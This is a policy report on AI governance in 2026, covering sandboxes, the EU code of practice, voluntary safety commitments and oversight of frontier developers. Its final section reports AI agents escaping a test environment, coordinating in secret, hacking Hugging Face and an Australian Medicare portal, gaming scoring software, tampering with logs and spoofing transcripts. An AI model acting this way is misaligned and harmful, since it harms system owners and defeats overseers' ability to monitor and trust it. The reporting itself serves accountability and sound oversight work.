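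The argument is strong for day-to-day exchanges between engineers but weaker as a reason to let developers decide whether a test happens. Voluntary access also has not prevented coercion, since the department that houses CAISI forced Fable 5 off the market. Developers already have to consider what officials might do with bad news, and no law defines when officials may act.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and strengthen CAISI, because no state can match its expertise and access. OpenAI would also benefit from a single national system instead of many state ones, but the point about expertise is sound, especially for classified threats.

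A law could require developers to give a government institute access to their models without regulating every conversation between engineers and testers. Developers might have to submit each frontier model a fixed number of days before release and tell the institute in writing how they had responded to its findings. The institute would publish a summary on the day of release, leaving out anything useful to attackers. Engineers could still share more than the law required. If Congress also wanted a power to block releases, it could give that power to a separate body, so that testers would not have to negotiate access and threaten a ban at the same time.

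With Astra, a fixed testing period might have made more difference than a veto. UK AISI had already found the attacks but needed more time to learn whether they would happen outside a simulation, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait for the answer.

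## Does early dialogue with regulators make products safer?

CAISI and UK AISI can only report what they find, but some bodies that talk to developers early can later refuse a product, order changes to it or fine its maker. That power makes their advice harder to ignore, but it also gives developers more reason to be careful about what they reveal.

This kind of dialogue takes three main forms. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator supervises a trial of the product under an agreed plan. When a company seeks formal advice before applying for approval, it describes the evidence it intends to collect, and the regulator comments on whether that evidence would be good enough. In joint drafting, companies and other interested parties help write a code that turns a law's general duties into specific steps, and the regulator then uses the code to judge compliance.

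### One medical device in the AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the UK, tried out a sandbox for medical AI, called the AI Airlock, in 2024 and early 2025. About 40 developers applied. The agency chose five, one of which became insolvent, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The four that finished included AutoMedica, whose product SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions about diagnosis, drugs and treatment.

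SmartGuideline uses a large language model, which can state falsehoods as fluently as facts (a "hallucination"). To prevent this, the software looks up relevant passages in official sources and bases its answer on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The sources are mainly guidelines from NICE, the body that advises Britain's health service on good care. UK device law dates from 2002 and was written for devices that behave predictably, so the agency wanted to know whether such a safeguard could meet the law's requirements.

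AutoMedica signed non-binding terms of engagement and designed the tests with a case manager from MHRA. The two sides met at least weekly through the winter, and a committee of outside experts advised them. Taking part did not shorten the legal route to market, and MHRA had made clear that selection for the Airlock was not an approval.

In the main test, licensed doctors each put a randomly assigned clinical question to either AutoMedica's SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which. Human reviewers checked the answers. AutoMedica tested an early version of SmartGuideline and then an improved one.

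| | Early test: SmartGuideline | Early test: ChatGPT-4o | Later test: SmartGuideline | Later test: ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 413 | 80 | 436 | 436 |
| Hallucinations | 0 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 | 23 (5.3%) |
| Failures to answer | 35 (8.5%) | 0 | 5 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The early version avoided false answers partly by giving fewer answers. It had strict safety rules, struggled with unfamiliar wording and lacked data on drugs, the subject of many of the questions. The later version had mostly overcome these limitations, but wording still mattered. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needed a referral, yet it did not answer a question about the "referral criteria" for the same disease.

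AutoMedica also asked 1,000 questions ten times each, and the answers varied much more in phrasing than in meaning. When 19 trainee family doctors tried the product, all thought its answers had at least moderate support from medical science, but 28% saw some potential for bias. They were mostly concerned that the official guidelines did not always represent the whole population.

Finding no hallucinations in 436 answers does not rule out a low hallucination rate. If the true rate were 0.7%, about one test of this size in 20 would find none, yet doctors who asked 10,000 questions would get about 70 false answers. The MHRA recognised that hallucinations may be too rare to show up before a product goes on sale, and recommended that guidance emphasise reporting afterwards.

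The pilot's risk scoring also counted a failure to answer as no clinical risk, because the doctor had received no information to act on. This seems generous, since a hurried doctor who gets no answer may rely on memory. The team ran out of time to compare SmartGuideline with doctors looking up the guidelines themselves, the comparison that matters most to patients.

The agency did not verify the results either. Its staff did not see the companies' technical files or test data, on the grounds that the pilot was meant to find gaps in the rules, not to assess devices. The test is decent evidence that looking up trusted sources reduces hallucinations, but it is not a regulator's finding that SmartGuideline is safe.

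### What the Airlock changed

The most direct safety finding came from another participant, Newton's Tree, which monitors medical AI after hospitals have installed it. Its system covered 180 reports at two hospitals and detected a pattern of staff relying too heavily on the AI at one of them, partly because of fatigue and time pressure. A test of the AI alone would have missed this because the problem was how staff used it.

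Researchers from the University of Nottingham evaluated the Airlock pilot and interviewed 25 participants. Participants said it had helped them test for safety more systematically. One added that the work was "something we need to do anyway", so the Airlock may have brought the tests forward without changing what the company eventually did. Companies also reported a higher public profile and more legitimacy, which they would value whether or not their products became safer.

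The second phase of the AI Airlock accepted seven products from 51 applications. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), products based on language models may start to do things outside their stated purpose unless something actively restrains them. A tool sold for writing up consultations might begin to suggest diagnoses, for example. The agency also concluded that having a doctor check the AI's work is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people check less carefully once they are used to a system that is usually right.

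These lessons are useful to a regulator, but they protect patients only if they change the rules or the products. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second phase, found that participants were very satisfied with the discussions and that their most consistent request was for the discussions to produce clearer guidance. Some found the workshops too theoretical, or thought that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them.

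In September 2026, a commission that the MHRA had set up a year earlier recommended "staged authorisations", under which a new model would first be used under close supervision and then be authorised for wider use if it performed safely. The commission also wants continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Staged authorisation would make supervised trials part of the approval process instead of a separate exercise for a few volunteers. The government said it would respond later.

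The Airlock's technical experts want 6 to 12 months for testing, but the second phase allowed only six months for the whole engagement. The health department has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026, so longer tests may now be possible.

### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. According to the law firm CMS, a July 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027 and allowed the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to open a sandbox for the whole EU.

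Article 57 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes* reproduces in full, sets out how a sandbox works. Suppose a start-up called Cedar has built software that ranks job applicants. Cedar and the national authority agree on a plan, such as a three-month trial with two employers and a weekly check of the rankings. During the trial, the authority explains what the law expects. If the software turns out to mark down older applicants unfairly, Cedar must correct it, and the authority can suspend the trial if no correction works.

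At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what Cedar did and learned. Cedar can show this report to the bodies that later assess its product. They must take it "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent, but Cedar must still pass the assessment.

Authorities also cannot fine Cedar for breaching the AI Act during the trial, as long as it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The same goes for other laws, such as those on data protection, but only where the authorities responsible for them took an active part and gave guidance. Cedar remains liable for damage to other people, so an applicant who suffers a loss because of the software could still sue.

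This division is sensible. Cedar can ask an awkward question about an unclear rule without risking a penalty, but it still has a financial reason to avoid hurting anyone, and the public does not have to bear the cost of its experiment. Cedar may still not be fully candid, though, because a company that expects to be sued will be careful about what it puts in writing.

Outsiders may learn little about individual products. An exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and a company has reason to refuse if the report is embarrassing. National authorities must publish annual reports, or extracts from them, covering incidents and lessons, so general findings should become public.

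The sandboxes may not attract enough companies and staff. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three challenges for member states: building enough capacity, coordinating with one another and making the schemes attractive to providers. Poor coordination could also let companies seek out the most lenient authority. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) cites a World Bank warning from the financial sector that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

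Sandboxes also work better for products with a stated purpose, such as a hiring tool or a medical device, because a regulator can design a trial around that purpose. This is harder for a frontier model, which has thousands of uses, and some of its dangers appear during training or the developer's internal use, before anyone would bring it to a sandbox.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known study of a sandbox's effects comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016 and admitted companies in successive groups. The economist Giulia Cornelli and her co-authors found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half. Participants were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

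Because companies entered at different times, the researchers could compare those already inside with those that joined later. All of them had wanted to join and had qualified, which makes this study stronger than a simple comparison of members with non-members. But none of these results measures safety. Investors may pay more because a regulator has examined the product, or because they expect quicker permission to sell it. Neither reason implies that customers lost less money to faulty or fraudulent services, and a company with more capital can also spread a bad product faster.

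Studies of medicines come somewhat closer to measuring safety. A company developing a drug can ask the European Medicines Agency for scientific advice on its planned trials. For example, the company might propose to measure whether a heart drug lowers cholesterol over six months, and the agency might reply that it needs evidence of fewer heart attacks over two years. The advice binds neither side, but the company learns of the objection before paying for the trial.

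Jan Regnström and his colleagues examined 188 applications to the agency that had an outcome between 2004 and 2007, of which 137 succeeded. They checked whether companies had followed the agency's advice on the main result to measure, the treatment to compare the drug with and the statistical methods. Obtaining advice made no clear difference by itself. Companies that followed it succeeded much more often than companies that had never asked for it, while those that asked but didn't follow it succeeded less often. A later study of the agency's advice by Hofer and colleagues found the same link between following it and approval. It also found that many companies had improved inadequate trial plans after the agency commented on them.

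Approval is a better sign of safety than fundraising, because the agency weighs a drug's risks against its benefits before approving it. But the same agency gives the advice and judges the application, so a company that follows the advice may have produced better evidence or may just have learned what the agency likes to see. To tell which, researchers would need data on outcomes after approval, such as how often drugs from each group caused unexpected harm or were withdrawn from the market.

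Companies that follow regulators' advice may also have better drugs to begin with, just as careful firms may be more likely to join a safety group. A company with a weak drug has a reason to refuse advice to run a larger trial, because the trial would probably expose the weakness. Companies that followed the advice would then win approval more often even if the advice had no effect.

Company size may skew the results in a similar way, since large companies can more easily afford the trial the agency wants and also have more practice at winning approval. Regnström and his colleagues found that larger companies succeeded more often. Statistical adjustment can account for size, but not fully for what a company privately suspects about its own drug.

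Admitting products to sandboxes by lottery would give a much clearer answer. Sandboxes often have more suitable applicants than places, so a regulator could shortlist products, choose among them at random and later compare incident reports for those admitted and those turned away. A single scheme with seven places is too small for this, but the EU's national sandboxes could pool their results.

### The EU's code of practice

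Frontier developers have had most of their early dialogue with an enforcing regulator through the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Act describes many of those duties only in general terms. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the code to fill in the detail, with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and campaign groups.

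The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced ones. The safety chapter makes dialogue routine, because companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office their general plan for managing severe risks, and then a report on each covered model when they put it on the European market.

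Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and France's Mistral among the first signatories. Anthropic also signed, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but it remained subject to the AI Act.

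Signing the code mainly makes it easier to show compliance. A signatory can point to the code, whereas Meta has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. The Commission also said in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code. Signatories therefore know in advance what the regulator will look for, but they do not get the protection from fines that a sandbox offers.

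### From cooperation to enforcement

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models for the first year. *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office committed to a collaborative approach in that period. A signatory could ask how to interpret the code, submit an imperfect document and improve it without risking a fine.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

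Signatories still deal with the AI Office about the same documents, but the office can now follow a friendly question with a formal demand. For example, if it had been testing GPT-6 Astra when UK AISI ran out of time, it could have insisted on continued access. The Omnibus also expanded the office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

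The Commission's enforcement powers could make companies more guarded, as supporters of voluntary testing fear. They could also have made the earlier conversations more productive, because companies knew throughout the first year that the powers were coming and had a reason to settle disagreements first. Four months of enforcement is too short to tell which effect is larger. The Commission could help by publishing how many model reports it has received and how often its questions led a company to change something.

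### Does the regulator start to think like the company?

Critics of early dialogue worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribes or promises of a job, because officials who spend months with a company's engineers depend on them for data, examples and vocabulary, and may come to see the problem as the company does.

The Airlock contains a mild example. AutoMedica, which had built its product around retrieval-augmented generation, supplied the test results, and the MHRA's report then recommended that official guidance encourage the technique. This may well be good advice, since the tests found 23 hallucinations without the technique and none with it. But the team had not tested whether the approach worked across different AI models, and a company with another solution to the same problem had no comparable chance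 to persuade the regulator. The agency did take precautions. Members of its supervising groups declared their interests, and one person described those groups as a "firewall" between the agency and the companies.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, complained in 2025 that model providers had their own workshops with the experts writing the EU code, while most other participants had fewer chances to influence them. In March of that year, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that a draft of the code made it optional to assess some risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

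Unequal access followed by a weaker draft is what regulatory capture would look like, but it could also have an innocent explanation. The experts needed technical details that only the providers had, and the experts may have thought nobody yet knew how to measure some of those risks well. The industry also did not get everything it wanted, since the final text still asked for more than Meta would accept.

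Defenders of early contact reply that a regulator who avoids companies will write rules that do not work, and the AI Act supports their argument. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, acknowledges that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The postponed rules protect nobody until they apply.

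But the Omnibus also shows how hard it is to distinguish a practical correction from regulatory capture. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. After stakeholders said this was a burden, especially for small firms, legislators required companies only to take measures that support such understanding. The burden may have been real, but the companies that complained about it also benefited from the change.

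The Airlock's second phase gave regulators a better reason to listen to companies. DeepX AI, which makes software for skin conditions, wanted to know what it should do if its product worked less well on skin tones that were scarce in its British data. Correcting such a fault changes a regulated device, and the UK had no clear, fast route for making such changes. A regulator who had never discussed this with a developer might demand a full new assessment for every change as a precaution, which would leave some patients with a worse tool for longer.

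The agency has proposed a plan, agreed in advance, that specifies which changes a company may make and how it must test them. Here too the regulator needs to hear from people outside the company, because a correction that helps one group of patients can make the product worse for another. Woodnewton recommended involving patients and the public more in the next phase.

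## Have developers kept the safety promises they made together?

Most of the promises that frontier developers have made as a group are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law obliges a company to keep. Companies that sign the EU's code, by contrast, answer to a regulator that can fine them. Groups of developers made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026.

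### What could make a company keep its word

A developer that breaks a promise can still face consequences. Journalists may embarrass it, and employees who joined because of its safety record may protest or leave. Large customers can write the promise into their contracts, which makes it legally binding.

Whether a company keeps a promise depends mostly on whether anyone would notice it being broken. Suppose a company saves $50 million by breaking a promise and loses $100 million if outsiders find out. With a 20% chance of being found out, the expected loss is $20 million and the company still comes out ahead, but with an 80% chance, the expected loss is $80 million, which is more than it saves. Vague wording helps the company because it can always argue that it kept the promise.

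Employees are the most likely to notice a broken promise, but their employer can fire them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that recent firings at OpenAI expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he sees the cases that go wrong, but OpenAI's staff have had good reason this year to be careful about raising concerns.

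A regulator can also treat a broken public promise as deception. The FTC can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It used this power against Facebook over broken privacy promises, in a case that ended in 2012 with an order and no fine. After the FTC accused Facebook of violating that order, the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. This power fits safety promises less well, since few people choose a chatbot because of what its maker has said about biological weapons.

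### California calls OpenAI's assurances deceptive

State attorneys general have similar powers. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under a state law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that the company failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from a test environment.

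Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he describes. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI also pointed to the technical reports it has published since July. No court has yet tested the allegations.

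If the state wins, breaking safety promises would become riskier, but companies might also promise less, because a developer that never describes its monitoring cannot mislead anyone about it. Lawsuits over deception therefore work best alongside a law that requires companies to describe their safety practices.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

Neither kind of law backed the 2023 White House commitments. Seven companies signed that July and eight more in September. Apple joined the following summer, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy), and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated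 content, publish what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI on major social problems.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

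A zero for security means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection for a company's weights. The company may still have protected them, since it has a fair reason not to describe its defences to thieves. Conversely, a company that publishes a good security policy and ignores it would score well. OpenAI's 83% is a high score for disclosure, and it is compatible with the failures that California alleges a year later.

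The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. That is weak evidence that membership helps, because the Forum admits only companies that publish guidelines on risk.

Wang and colleagues found the commitments so vague that it was often unclear what a company had to do. For instance, companies promised to "invest" in securing model weights, but the commitment set no amount or standard. The government also created no way to monitor the companies or report their progress to the public. More than two years later, the researchers still thought it highly uncertain what the companies had done to fulfil their promises. A separate set of White House commitments in 2024, on sexual images made or shared without consent, avoided some of these faults.

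### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The next joint promise was easier to check. In May 2024, 16 companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and a few others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks and at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

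Most of the leading developers published safety frameworks, though not always on time. Musk's xAI released a draft in February 2025, said it would finish within three months, and took about six. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, counted twelve companies with frameworks. At least four of the signatories therefore seem to have missed the deadline by most of a year.

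Stelling and her colleagues also graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, but a company could have scored 52% just by copying the best practices already published in the other frameworks.

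The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, collects public evidence and companies' survey answers for its AI Safety Index, then asks a panel of experts to give the companies letter grades. The highest grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+. A panel can weigh conduct that a checklist did not anticipate, but another panel might grade more generously, and readers cannot easily tell which evidence affected a grade.

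Neither method can establish whether a company follows its framework out of public view, because a grader would need internal records to check that. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer, but they cover one company and only some subjects.

California has since given these documents some legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

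### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the best-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February, removed that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company promised instead to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

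Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to study the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that a promise to stop alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Critics read the change as evidence that a voluntary pledge lasts only until it becomes hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

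Anthropic's argument is coherent, but most of it was equally true in 2023, when it already had competitors. By 2026 a pause would have hurt it far more. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for a developer whose rivals were ahead. Anthropic could correctly answer that each company sets its own thresholds, but that is also the promise's main weakness.

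OpenAI had written a similar exception into its own framework in 2025, allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Such exceptions can undo a joint promise without anyone openly breaking it. For example, if two developers will each pause only after the other does, neither will pause.

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model later in the year shows that a company may do more than its policy requires. But nobody outside the company could have demanded that delay or relied on it in advance.

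### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. CNA reported that officials met company representatives on 3 December and set dates for some of the work.

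| What each company undertook in September | Date set in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor its models and stop them hacking | Announce a process by 31 December; minimum standards by 31 January | How strict the standards must be |
| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | 31 December | The team's size and powers |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | 31 December | Who counts as independent, and what the public will see |
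| An independent board committee that oversees all this | "Aim" to meet by 31 January | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

Trump called the AI Accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

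The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. Its four undertakings, down from eight, all concern how a company controls its models, and officials followed up within ten weeks. It also asks for outside scrutiny of those controls. But the signatories did not set a common testing method or appoint a shared auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns.

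The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs its monitoring to check 1% of what its AI agents do. If the monitoring reliably checks that 1%, the developer would pass, even though nobody looks at the other 99%. An auditor could object that 1% is too little, but the four undertakings do not require this. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the undertakings do not mention publishing the report.

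Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is fair, since each company picks its own auditor under the Accord. New California laws, signed in October, create a process for validating AI auditors, which may eventually give the public a partial answer.

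### What the six have done by December

OpenAI and Anthropic have done the most in public. OpenAI says its agreements with four outside assessors support its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, although the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI has also published conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules for the assessors, and its board already had a safety committee. Anthropic has brought in METR and hired Accenture.

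The Accord probably caused little of this, because Amodei and Altman had both promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, more than two weeks before it was signed. The Accord's effect should be easier to see at the other four companies, which had not made that promise.

Meta does not appear to have named an auditor. Google, Meta and xAI all agreed to some outside testing earlier in the year, before the Accord, but those arrangements cover only part of its terms. It is much less clear what Google, Nvidia and xAI have changed since September. Nvidia is an unusual case because it mainly sells chips to the companies that train frontier models. All six companies accepted the common dates at the December meeting, and none of those dates has passed yet.

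### Are precise promises kept more often?

The promises vary in how precisely they were worded and how easily outsiders could check them. The table includes some promises that companies made individually, because there are too few joint ones to compare.

| Promise | Can outsiders check it? | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 (Seoul) | Yes | Most leading developers did; several signatories did not |
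| Finish a draft framework within three months (xAI, 2025) | Yes | Kept about three months late |
| Add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year (OpenAI, 2025) | Yes | Kept about six weeks early |
| Give a fifth of its existing computing power to long-term safety research (OpenAI, 2023) | Not without internal data | Broken, according to former staff quoted by Fortune |
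| Invest in protecting model weights (White House, 2023) | Hardly | Unknown for most companies |
| Build no model whose risks exceed the threshold (Seoul) | Only if the threshold is measurable | No public test |

Companies seem to keep promises more often when the promises have a deadline and a result that anyone can see. A precise figure is not enough if outsiders can't check it. For example, only insiders could know whether a research team received a promised fifth of its company's computing power.

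The promise about OpenAI's directors had unusual backing because it was part of a signed agreement with California's attorney general, who had the power to oppose the company's restructuring. OpenAI met it in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher. The critical scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still also sit on the company's board.

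The comparison is also biased. Companies find it easiest to be precise about promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing a document or filling a seat, and tend to be vague about the most costly ones, such as holding back a finished model. Precise promises might therefore be kept more often even if the wording had no effect on anyone's behaviour. The broken promise on computing power fits this explanation, since it was precise but expensive to keep.

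The Accord's December deadlines mostly cover the promises that are easiest to keep. Any of the six developers can hire an auditor by December 31, and a press release will be enough to prove that it has done so.

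## Did these channels work when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

The White House Accord came after a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's systems, often while a developer was testing the agents. How quickly the companies noticed, and whom they told, is better evidence of how well the three channels work than any promise. The two cases with the fullest timelines both involve OpenAI.

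| | Hugging Face | Australia's Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Who found it | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| When a public authority heard | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September, from OpenAI |
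| When the public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 23 September, from the prime minister |

### The victim noticed first

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced some of their safeguards and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

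OpenAI could have noticed the problem sooner. Its technical report describes how agents used a piece of shared software to communicate with one another in May, then compromised the same software in early July and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

An embedded evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs might have asked in May why supposedly isolated agents were communicating with each other, but would not necessarily have done better than OpenAI's own staff, who had the same logs and more reason to read them.

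It also took a week after the attack ended to identify whose agents they were. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events, but it could not post them to the Frontier Model Forum's channel because it is not a member. If victims could send such traces to every frontier developer at once, each developer could search its own records within hours. The Forum's agreement already covers technical traces of attackers. Its members would only need to accept reports from outsiders and answer honestly when the attacking agents were their own.

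### Three investigators, six days

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. They worked there for six days in total, unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

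About 1,200 agents in separate test environments had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt wrote in a summary that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked, whereas in July the companies had described them as looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. Hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer. The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so an auditor who relies on an agent's own record of what it did could miss the worst behaviour.

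OpenAI could redact the investigation's report, though Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The larger problem was the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the messages that agents had exchanged in May, which are probably the best evidence of whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. It also missed the Medicare break-in by eight days. OpenAI had recorded that break-in two weeks before the report came out, but Australians did not hear about it for another four weeks.

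METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and could take weeks or months. METR also suggests quicker initial inquiries to establish basic facts. The August report is a good example of what a quick inquiry can do, but it was not a root-cause investigation.

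### Twelve weeks to reach the Australian government

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. When the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and copied public and non-public material. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

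Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

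The Australian government therefore added to the delay, but OpenAI caused most of it. The break-in went undetected for about eight weeks, and OpenAI then knew about it for four weeks before telling the government. Throughout that time, the portal had a flaw that its owner did not know about and somebody else could have exploited.

OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation so that it could give agencies a detailed account. It has accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI did not need a finished investigation to tell Services Australia that its portal had a security flaw, though there is some value in checking facts before alarming a government.

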